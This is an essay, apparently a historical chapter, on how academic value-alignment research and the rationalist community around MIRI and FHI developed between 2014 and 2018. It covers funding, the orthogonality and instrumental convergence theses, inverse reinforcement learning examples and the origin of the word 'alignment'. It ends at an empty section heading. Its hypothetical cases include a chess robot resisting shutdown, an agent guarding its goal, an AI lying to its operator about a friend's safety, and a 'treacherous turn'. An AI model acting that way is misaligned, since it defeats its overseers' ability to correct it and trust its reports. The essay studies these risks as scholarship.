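# Early academic work on value alignment and its relation to the rationalist AI safety community, 2014 to 2018

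## The research communities before 2014

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's objectives match what people value. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they want (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*). Around 2014, two groups took up the problem. University researchers who worked on story generation, robots that share a space with people, and machine morality began to write about "value alignment". Meanwhile, a separate community, which had formed around a website and a few small institutes and was mainly concerned with human extinction, was renaming its own problem "AI alignment".

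The extent of contact between the two groups still affects how people see the field. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) describe AI safety and AI ethics as two divided camps and trace the safety camp's intellectual roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They also cite critics who hold that the safety camp's ties to the community around Bostrom and Yudkowsky made it ideologically uniform and kept outsiders out.

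### The rationalist safety community in 2013

The community's oldest institution began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Until 2004, the institute consisted of Yudkowsky doing research alone. Its founders had assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to studying how to make such a mind safe. From 2001, he used the term Friendly AI for both advanced AI that benefits humans and the study of how to build it.

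In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the question of whose wishes a Friendly AI should serve. Under "coherent extrapolated volition" the AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wished they were. "Extrapolated" refers to working out these idealised wishes, and "coherent" to the parts of them on which people agree. The proposal did not include an algorithm. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) listed the extrapolation of human values among the "philosophy problems" that nobody yet knew how to state crisply.

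For most of the years from 2006 to 2012, the institute did more outreach than research. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and bias, first on the group blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the forum he launched in 2009. Readers of those essays became the "rationalist" community. In 2012 the institute's training work in reasoning skills split off as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The new name was deliberately vague because researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013).

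The renamed institute then gave up most of its outreach to concentrate on mathematics. A typical problem was the "Löbian obstacle" to designing an AI that can safely rewrite itself. An AI that reasons in a formal logic cannot, in general, prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy. MIRI chose such problems partly for a tactical reason. It argued that broader work on AI risk depended on assumptions other researchers might not share, whereas a mathematician could enjoy a clearly stated problem without thinking it socially important. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of it going online.

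Friendly AI research was a very small field. The part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* on Friendly AI research records that the institute had five full-time staff at the end of 2013, one of them a researcher. MIRI (2014) estimated that "perhaps fewer than five" people worldwide worked full-time and explicitly on Friendly AI.

MIRI raised its money mainly from people already in the community. In the year to the end of February 2014 it took in about $1.66 million, a little over half of it from three technology entrepreneurs: Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in cryptocurrency, Peter Thiel $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn $100,000. It received no grants, though some applications were pending. The fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) also reports a survey of donors who had given more than $3,000. Of about 35 respondents, 21 had first learned of MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong,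 and four more through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it so hard to raise money from people new to its ideas that it planned to direct them to the community first and ask for donations later.

MIRI appealed to several groups, including effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and it made its case in the movement's own terms. It argued that future people vastly outnumber present ones, so the long-run course of civilisation matters most; that the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is the point at which that course is easiest to change; and that research on making such AI safe is tractable, urgent and uncrowded. MIRI also had personal ties to the movement. In October 2013 it held a strategy meeting with members including Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

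The community's main university ally was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from its start in 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. It began with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, then the largest in Oxford's history, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI studied existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. By August 2015, FHI and MIRI each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

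### The argument that held it together

The case for worrying about AI has several steps, and it helps to consider them separately because a person can accept the early ones and reject the last.

The argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, so an extremely intelligent machine could care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not predict which goals real machines will have, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. It serves mainly to answer the objection that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself what is right, which is more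 or less what MIRI's founders had once believed.

Another difficulty is that any stated goal leaves things out, and an agent that is good at optimising will find where the statement differs from the intention. In an example from Stuart Armstrong of FHI, a very capable AI told to keep humans safe and happy might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. GiveWell stresses that the danger lies in the intense pursuit of a precise but flawed goal. The AI in Armstrong's example has not misunderstood anyone, so understanding people better would not in itself make it safer.

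The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to show that people cannot count on noticing a mistake in an agent's goal and fixing it. Bostrom argues that many different agents will have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, because some aims are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can do little for its goal, and keeping the goal as it is, since an agent whose goal changes will stop working for the original one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same point with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. He argued that such a robot will resist being turned off unless its designers are very careful. If it expects to play a thousand more games when left on and none when unplugged, then by its only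 standard, any way of preventing the unplugging that means giving up fewer than a thousand games is worthwhile, even if the robot has no fear of death. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later page on the same site, adds that the robot would resist an attempt to make it like checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom lists exceptions to what he considers a strong tendency. An agent might change its own goal to make a promise credible to others, or because storing part of the goal takes more resources than that part is worth. A more serious limit is that the reasoning applies only to systems that plan ahead in pursuit of a goal. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might well arrive first as tools that do not act this way, and GiveWell counted that among its reasons for uncertainty.

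The last step of the argument is that the machine could overpower people. A chess robot that resists being switched off would not cause extinction otherwise. In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the whole argument to academic readers, Bostrom argued at length that a machine might have that power. Before the book, the topic had appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, had a professional interest in how societies steer new technology. He thought Bostrom had thoroughly refuted the idea that the risk could be ignored, but he found the case for a sudden takeover by a single AI unsettled and presented three objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a name for many separate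 mental skills, so no project could improve it in one place and leave the rest of the world behind. Katja Grace, a researcher, found little evidence that putting more effort into a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the idea that an AI would accelerate its own development. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in machine learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block progress in AI research, and that the same obstacle perhaps limits human brains.

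Two of these three objections appeared on the community's own websites, Hanson's on Overcoming Bias and Grace's on LessWrong. Bengio, the only one of the three from mainstream machine learning, made his in a magazine interview. This fits what GiveWell found when it looked for informed critics, which was that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before an open letter of January 2015.

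### Three academic fields with other problems to solve

Researchers in interactive narrative build systems that generate stories or let a user act inside one. They long struggled to reconcile the author's plot with the player's freedom. Players eventually do something that breaks the plot, such as killing a character it depends on, and the software must then repair the plot without making their freedom feel fake. A second problem was that believable characters need a great deal of everyday knowledge. Tale-Spin, a story generator that James Meehan wrote in the 1970s, once produced a hungry bear who learns that there is a beehive in an oak tree, walks to the tree and eats the beehive. The bear's plan achieved its goal, but the program lacked unspoken knowledge about how people normally behave, and writing all of that in by hand took years.

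Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of robots that work with and around people. It grew out of remote control, since technicians operated many of the earliest robots from a distance. Early work drew on engineering psychology, ergonomics and the analysis of accidents, as Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI Development for the Public Interest*. As robots became more autonomous, their operators became supervisors, and by the 1990s HRI had its own conference. Researchers then began to model the interaction from the robot's side. A self-driving car that is changing lanes, for example, has to predict whether the driver in the next lane will give way. HRI researchers set out to prevent physical accidents, whereas Andrus and colleagues identify extinction as the defining harm for AI safety. Both groups worry about machines that act on a mistaken model of what a person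 wants, but the harms they consider differ greatly in scale.

Machine ethics tries to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. Its cases came from jobs that people already planned to give to machines. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, worked on a robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot must choose between respecting the refusal and telling a doctor, and the right choice depends on how much harm a missed dose would do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on military robots that would obey the laws of war. Machine ethics was the field closest in subject to Friendly AI, and the two had some contact. Omohundro spoke after Arkin in 2008, and discussed the chess robot because Arkin had joked that some in the audience might wish he were talking about chess machines. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's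 director in 2013, urged machine ethicists to adopt the "security mindset" of computer security specialists, according to an archived encyclopaedia entry, *Friendly artificial intelligence*. He wanted them to think less about how a moral machine would work and more about how it could fail.

### Rewards, and how to infer them

One piece of technical machinery turns up again and again in what these groups wrote after 2014. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that says how much reward each state or action earns. Gabriel and Ghazavi, following the standard textbook, list the other usual parts of such an agent: a policy, which is its way of choosing actions; a value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect in the long run from a given situation; and a model, with which it predicts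 what its actions will do. ("Value" here is a technical word for expected reward and has nothing to do with human values, an unlucky coincidence in this subject.)

The wrong-goal problem in Bostrom's argument can arise without superintelligence. Suppose a robot carries letters across a courtyard from the gate to a door. Its designer gives it 10 points for reaching the door and takes off 1 point for every step. The direct way takes three steps and crosses a flower bed, while the way round takes five. At first the robot wanders about and loses points. After reaching the door by chance a few times, it learns that the square next to the door is worth 9, and then it learns the value of each earlier square, back to the gate. From there the direct way is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the way round 10 − 5 = 5. The robot learns to trample the flowers because its reward function takes no account of them, and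 more training only makes it do so more reliably.

The designer could add a penalty for the flower bed, but then somebody has to think of everything that matters and put a number on it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot instead watches how a person behaves and infers the reward function that the person seems to pursue. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000. Suppose the human letter carrier always takes the long way, and let *c* be the unknown penalty she assigns to stepping on the flowers. The direct way is worth 7 − *c* to her, and the long way is worth 5. If she chooses the better of the two, then 5 ≥ 7 − *c*, so the robot can infer, without being told, that the flowers matter to her and that *c* is at least 2.

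It has not learned how much they matter, since a cost of 3 and a cost of 3,000 explain her walk equally well. A reward function that is zero everywhere also explains it, because someone who gains nothing from any route has no reason to avoid this one. A common remedy is to assume that people choose a little randomly and favour the better option more strongly when the difference is larger. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing one route over another are *e* raised to the difference in their worth. If the carrier goes round on nine days out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so 5 − (7 − *c*) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and the cost *c* is about 4.2.

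That number depends on an assumption about how she chooses. She may enjoy the walk, or may never have noticed that she can cut across. In either case she would behave the same way, and the robot would draw the wrong conclusion. To learn values from behaviour, a machine needs a theory of how values produce behaviour, and such theories are easy to get wrong.

### People on both sides

The academic and rationalist communities overlapped. FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, and Bostrom published *The Superintelligent Will* in *Minds and Machines*, an ordinary academic journal. The paper quotes Yudkowsky at length and credits Omohundro with the pioneering work on instrumental goals. Joint authorship was also common. The 2013 publications listed under strategic research in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) include one by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, one by Bostrom and Carl Shulman of MIRI, and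 one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a MIRI research associate. Paul Christiano, another research associate, was a doctoral student at Berkeley. FHI hosted MIRI's workshop of November 2013.

A university affiliation is weak evidence of which community a researcher belonged to. The rationalist community lacked established academics from outside its own circle. Almost all of the 35 researchers who attended MIRI's workshops in 2013 were under 30. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three held a faculty post of assistant professor or above. MIRI admits that when it approached leading researchers, their most common complaint was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of reading.

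Muehlhauser, who wrote that review, found earlier academic work on something similar to every open problem that Yudkowsky had described. Moral philosophers such as John Rawls and Peter Railton had developed forerunners of coherent extrapolated volition, and researchers on "adjustable autonomy" had studied when a machine should hand control back to a person. He concluded that one could present Friendly AI "in ways palatable to academia", and that people with no interest in the larger cause could do much of the work. But he also thought that researchers who did not have Friendly AI in mind could work all day on something very close to it and produce nothing useful. If he was right, borrowing a vocabulary would not be enough to join the two groups.

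### How to tell whether two groups met

A claim that one field influenced another, or that the two had no contact, is easier to check if one looks at ideas, funding and publications separately.

Two communities share a framing if they describe the same failure, not just if they both use the word "alignment". We can measure this by checking which steps of Bostrom's argument each side accepts. For example, a roboticist who thinks that designers write bad reward functions accepts the step about flawed goals, but she may have no view on whether machines would resist correction and may think the step about takeover is absurd. She shares part of the framing, and a comparison should specify which part.

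Shared money means the same donors or grantmakers paid for work on both sides. In 2013 individual donors funded MIRI, which received no grants, while academic research in these fields relied largely on public funds. The US National Science Foundation supported even Brundage's review of *Superintelligence*. Money is the easiest of the three to trace, but it can mislead because a grant reflects the funder's view of the work's purpose, which the researcher may not have shared.

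Shared citations means that each community cites the other's work and, ideally, that people from both write papers together. The direction of citation matters because a small group that wants recognition will cite a large one whether or not anyone in the large group reads the small group's work. It also matters how a paper uses the work it cites. A paper that cites Bostrom in its opening paragraph but doesn't use his argument after that acknowledges the other community without building on its work.

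## How the problem got its name in 2014

The problem was described in print more than fifty years before it had a settled name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed machines that learn. Checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he thought similar programs might one day decide when to fire the missiles in a "push-button war". Such a program could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the program might win on points while destroying the country. In his peacetime example, the owner of a bottle factory sets the factory to produce as much as possible and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

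Wiener thought people would fail to correct such machines because the machines are fast, but later writers tend to leave this out. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote his best-known sentence, about being sure of the purpose we put into a machine, without the clause explaining that people will not have the information to step in before the machine has finished. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, omits the same clause in a set of slides that MIRI hosts, where he uses the sentence, along with King Midas, to introduce "value misalignment". The omission changes the argument a little. Wiener's factory owner hasn't noticed the problem, whereas Omohundro's chess robot tries to stop people from unplugging it. Wiener did worry about machines gaining the upper hand, though. He compared them to slaves, whose masters want them to be both clever and obedient, and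 thought nobody could fully have both.

The phrase "value alignment" had appeared in a title by 2002. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) starts from the principal-agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) delegates a job to an employee (the agent) without being able to trust him. He has interests of his own, so she has to find incentives that make it worth his while to do what she wants. In the paper, the principal is the user of a machine and the agent is the machine. This adds a complication, because the machine can perceive and do only a few things, so the two do not describe the situation in the same terms.

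For example, if the letter-carrying robot from the previous section cannot perceive flowers, its owner cannot simply penalise it for trampling them. She could instead penalise it for leaving the paving, provided that it can feel the difference between stone and soil. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions necessary for trust between two such parties and proved that it is always possible to create them. Their proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to produce the conditions. Meeting these necessary conditions does not guarantee trust, and the paper ends with distinctions that help the user rank how well she can expect different agents to behave.

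They presented this work at a spring symposium of AAAI, the main American society for AI research. AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* also includes papers on a driver-assistance system, stable control by reinforcement learning and how monkeys learn safely. Shapiro continued the work with Gervasio in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, a plan to combine an agent that makes choices by a numerical measure of utility with research on interfaces that adapt to their users. A 2004 paper at another AAAI symposium proposed a method for building agents that provably act in their users' best interests, which is close to Russell's wording ten years later. But few researchers took up the 2002 paper. A LessWrong commenter who looked it up after 2020 counted 18 citations and thought Russell might have got the phrase from it, but offered no evidence that he had read it.

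### October to December 2014

The dates for 2014 come partly from drafts of MIRI's research agenda. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, later checked these drafts and found that they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Even before the change, some drafts included phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

Russell first used the term prominently in an online argument that same November. Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk dated 14 November on the website Edge, that the danger came less from AI itself than from the quasi-religious mythology around it. Edge invited other scientists to comment. MIRI was unimpressed by several of the answers. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), posted on 18 November, it complained that some participants had probably not had time to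 read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Russell's comment arrived later than most of the others. He wrote that people needed only a convincing argument that AI had a more than infinitesimal chance of ending the world, not proof that it would. He thought the trouble lay in the utility function, the numerical score used to rank a machine's possible outcomes. This function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in existence and acquire resources to do its task. He added that a small omission can do great harm, because if a goal depends on only some of the variables a machine controls, the machine will often push the rest to extreme values.

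A version of Wiener's bottle factory shows why. Suppose the factory has 10 units of power, and its controller sends *x* units to the production line and *y* to the ventilation, so that *x* + *y* = 10. If the goal counts only bottles, and more power makes more bottles, the best setting is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the workers without air. The controller shuts off the ventilation only because it uses power that could make bottles and the goal gives ventilation no weight.

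Russell argued that AI researchers should change their goal to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and should treat this as part of their field, much as fusion researchers treat containment. He also thought "the value alignment problem" needed solving even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where he was an external adviser, reported the comment on 8 December in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

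LessWrong readers had found Russell's new phrase before the end of November. One asked whether he had ever dealt with MIRI, and others replied that the 2009 edition of his textbook already cited Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI. Russell therefore knew the community's ideas at least five years before they had a term in common. Another reader thought the phrase could help MIRI with companies and academics, because it described a technical subfield separate from "the whole 'fate of humanity' thing".

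MIRI released its research agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) used the new word in its title and defined it on the second page. The word took a while to displace the other names for the problem. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015), written in answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, still used Bostrom's name for the task of building a superintelligence that wants good outcomes.

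### Who suggested the word

Documents cannot show who first used the word in private, and people remember it differently. In one of Bensinger's accounts, Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone had used it in public. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" because it did not want to imply that learning values was the whole problem. Bensinger also disliked "value alignment" because it could suggest that people and machines each have values and need to reach an agreement.

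Bensinger wrote a fuller version after a short talk with Yudkowsky. In it, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem", both disliked Bostrom's term "the control problem", and Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. In both versions the word "alignment" came from Russell, but neither makes clear whether he attached "value" to it, which was the point at issue in the later disagreement. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda, skimmed the fuller version and told Bensinger that it did not quite match his own recollections, though it might be better than nothing. Bensinger reported this himself and advised readers to treat his account with caution.

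A forum user who had co-hosted an event with Russell asked him there about the problem's name, and reported that Russell said he did not coin it. This may not contradict Bensinger's account, because Russell could have suggested the term to colleagues without having invented it, or he may have had a different phrase in mind from the one the user meant.

The written credit closest to the events is in Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015), a page on the explanatory website Arbital, where he says that Russell coined "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky started the page in March 2015 and last revised it in January 2017, so he gave the credit within about two years of the events. The dates of the drafts also favour a private suggestion over the rival theory that Bensinger picked up the word from Russell's published comment. The Edge discussion began on 14 November and MIRI's drafts had changed by the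 20th, so Bensinger would have had six days at most to pick up the word from a comment that came late in the discussion.

Most likely, Russell suggested "value alignment" or something close to it that autumn, and MIRI adapted it. Shapiro and Shachter had used the phrase earlier, and "aligned" is an ordinary word that MIRI's writers were already using occasionally.

### Goals or outcomes

Russell and MIRI were slow to notice that they meant different things by "alignment". According to Bensinger, they had understood the earlier term, "Friendly AI", differently, and the difference carried over to the new one. Russell wanted to give the machine good goals and make it defer to people, while MIRI wanted good results from powerful AI by any technical means that worked.

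Russell explained his view more fully in a later essay for Edge. He wrote that AI researchers had worked hard on maximising utility functions but had left the choice of function to others. He thought the machine should learn the function, perhaps by inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, and learns how to help someone who wants coffee without coming to want it itself.

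Stuart Russell admitted that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and that nobody knew whether small errors would become more dangerous as machines grew more capable. But he argued that people have left an enormous record of what they do and what they think of it, and that companies would have good economic reasons to solve the problem once they wanted to sell household robots and self-driving cars. He also suggested that a machine should begin with very broad uncertainty about what people value and should avoid risks, so that it asks before it does anything serious. Later work at Berkeley on robots that are unsure what people want starts from a similar idea.

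MIRI's meaning also covered limits on what a machine can do, including "boxing", or confining a machine so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow channels. Suppose engineers build a machine with bad goals but confine it so well that it can only offer proofs of theorems for people to check. This would be some progress on alignment in MIRI's sense but none in Russell's, because confining the machine does not change its goals.

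The 2014 agenda supports only part of this account. Soares and Fallenstein set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They spent about six pages on reliability and about one on learning values. One of their reliability problems involves a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copy will make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both defect. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of choice that takes this into account. Such a theory would matter for any agent that deals with others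 who can predict it, whatever people value.

Their definition is closer to Russell's than Bensinger's account would suggest. They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The machine that offers proofs from its box would not qualify. Yudkowsky's Arbital page gives the fully broad definition, describing AI alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This includes even the debate about how quickly an AI might gain in capability. "Value alignment" is one of seven design principles he lists, alongside corrigibility and transparency. Since he kept revising the page until 2017, it is weak evidence of what MIRI meant in 2014.

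He also explains there why he preferred "alignment" to other names. He wanted the word to suggest pointing a rocket in a direction. He thought "the control problem" sounded as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" sounded to him like a separate subject, whereas engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from their theory of how to build bridges.

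Russell and MIRI agreed about the danger and shared most of the framing, but they disagreed about which research addressed the problem. Russell's comment covers both the flawed goal and the drive to survive and gather resources, and he credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the serious arguments.

### MIRI's own case for learning values

MIRI considered value learning essential. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), which MIRI released in January 2015 as the last of six reports on its agenda, made the case for it. An ethics workshop at IJCAI-16, an international AI conference, later accepted a revised version, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

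Soares begins with a superintelligent machine whose task is to cure cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The machine might understand its makers perfectly well, like the AI in Armstrong's example that seals people in coffins. Soares compares it to people who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

Soares then argues that nobody can write the right goal by hand. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and building a more powerful machine to produce as much happiness as possible. Soares replies that the easiest way to satisfy the recogniser is to manufacture a great many small mechanical dolls that imitate happy people. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares also quotes Russell's point about neglected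 variables and compares it to a theorem in linear programming, by which the best solution lies at a corner of the range of possibilities. In the bottle factory example, that corner is the setting with no ventilation.

Patching the goal does not help much. If the owner adds a rule that ventilation must get at least 1 unit of power, the controller gives it exactly 1, even if the workers need 3. The rule only changes which extreme value the controller picks, and the owner has to foresee every such case.

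So the machine should learn from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats. Soares thinks this could go wrong in several ways. In a well-known parable, a program trained to spot tanks hidden in a wood learns only to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day. A machine trained on happy people labelled as good and suffering people labelled as bad might likewise learn to classify anything shaped like a person and claiming to be happy as good. It would need to identify what the examples leave open and ask about it, putting important questions, such as whether the people need brains, before minor ones about wind and altitude.

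Another difficulty is that the machine's model of the world may change. Suppose programmers teach it to make diamond, which they define by the arrangement of carbon atoms, and it then works out that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its new model no longer includes "atoms", it may find no diamond anywhere and lose its goal. It might also remove the part of itself that learns values, for the same reason Omohundro's chess robot would resist being made to like checkers. MIRI calls an architecture that avoids this corrigible, and Soares says that no complete proposal for such an architecture existed.

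He treats inverse reinforcement learning as a promising start, but the versions that existed then described human preferences in terms of what people observe. For example, an operator might have a friend who must go into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon him somewhere dangerous, use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life, and tell her that he is safe. If she believes the report, she observes a better outcome when the machine lies. A machine that tries to satisfy her preferences might also change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Its makers cannot simply forbid it to influence her, because every question it asks influences her a little.

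Russell had written in his Edge essay that learning human values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Soares could accept that, since he expects that a machine with a good model of people could work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. The hard part, for him, is designing the machine to act on this knowledge in the right way, and a bigger record of human behaviour does not solve that.

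Most of the case rests on thought experiments. The chief exception is a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. This shows that a search can exploit features its designers overlooked, but the algorithm was far too simple to resist correction or deceive anyone.

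Soares concludes that value learning is "but one component" of a safe superintelligent system, but the one that could make the system a success, because the other precautions only prevent disaster. He also worries that a successful machine, by doing what its operators want, could give a very small group control over humanity's future.

### Whose interests

The 2014 agenda referred to human interests. Soares and Fallenstein's rewritten version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), kept the original report number. In a footnote, they suggest "sentient beings" as more careful wording, to avoid benefiting people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

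In MIRI's next agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to keep a learning system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". They took their two main obstacles, the flawed goal and the drive for survival and resources, from Russell's comment. They wanted a system seeking a cure for Parkinson's disease to rent computers and search widely, but not to cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories. Several of their eight research topics are ways to limit the harm from an imperfect goal. For example, under "mild optimization" the system stops once it has done the job pretty well, and "impact measures" would penalise it for side effects.

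Bensinger attributes the change to MIRI's fading hope that the first advanced AI could carry out Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to settle the details in time, and the leading methods looked hard to analyse and aim. MIRI came to want an AI that could do a few limited but very difficult things, enough to stop other AIs from destroying the world. Its test case was to have an AI produce two strawberries identical down to the cells without doing anything strange or disruptive along the way. "Aligned" had come to mean something like "aimable". MIRI's usage had become narrower about whose wishes count but still allowed any technical method.

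Academics were similarly confused. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that AI researchers, when asked what they meant by "value-aligned", typically said aligned with the user's values. Russell had written of the values of the human race. The post objects that an economist would call a user's values in this sense preferences, and that something can suit one person's point of view without being objectively valuable.

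Paul Christiano defined alignment entirely by what the user wants. In his *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, first published on 7 April 2018, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what she wants. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks she wants them is aligned but mistaken. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he calls this kind of alignment "intent alignment" and gives an example of misalignment in which an AI wants a lot of paperclips while people want to flourish.

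Christiano had got the word from MIRI. He used to write about "AI control", and in a 2017 email discussion Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, between developers and the AI they build. Christiano thought he was adopting Bensinger's meaning, and later decided that he had probably misunderstood it. (The principal-agent problem was also where Shapiro and Shachter had begun, though nobody in the discussion seems to have had them in mind.)

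Another forum user complained that Christiano had narrowed the meaning of "alignment" and wanted everyone to go back to the earlier, broad one. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's broad definition rules out almost nothing. Researchers in AI ethics believe their work will help AI turn out well, and so do many people who are simply making AI more capable, so all of them could say they work on alignment. He also pointed out, correctly, that the 2014 agenda defines alignment in terms of goals. But his own definition leaves out a danger that the broad one includes, which is that an AI sincerely trying to help can still cause a catastrophe through a bad mistake.

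### How much present usage comes from MIRI

The LessWrong commenter who counted citations of the 2002 paper also argued that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least in part from MIRI. The evidence is a series of adoptions. Yudkowsky took up the term in 2015, and Christiano renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* sometime between 2016 and 2018. In April 2018 the safety researcher Rohin Shah started a newsletter with the phrase in its name, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the word in April 2020, six months before Brian Christian published his book *The Alignment Problem*. OpenAI and DeepMind have also used it. Russell switched to "provably beneficial AI" and then put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. By Bensinger's account, he had once disliked Bostrom's similar phrase as much as MIRI did.

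The claim is fairly well supported for the phrase "AI alignment", though "at least in part" makes it hard to refute, and the commenter traces MIRI's own use of the word back to Russell. The claim is much weaker for "value alignment". Gabriel and Ghazavi explain that term through Wiener and Russell, and connect it with "value sensitive design", a movement that since the early 1990s has asked engineers to consult the people a technology will affect. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), from research on multi-agent systems, describes value alignment in terms of values that change over time and differ between groups. In *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) tells students at Stanford that the aim is to design agents that do what we really want, which could mean what we intend, what we prefer or what is in our best interest. He also raises the possibility that the agent should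 do what is morally right, because people other than the user matter too.

These authors mostly ask whose values should count and who should decide, questions that MIRI's agendas largely leave out. But the academic usage is still connected to the rationalist community. Russell took much of his argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, and the first danger Gabriel and Ghazavi mention is a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak turns on its makers.

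## Georgia Tech's attempt to teach agents values from stories

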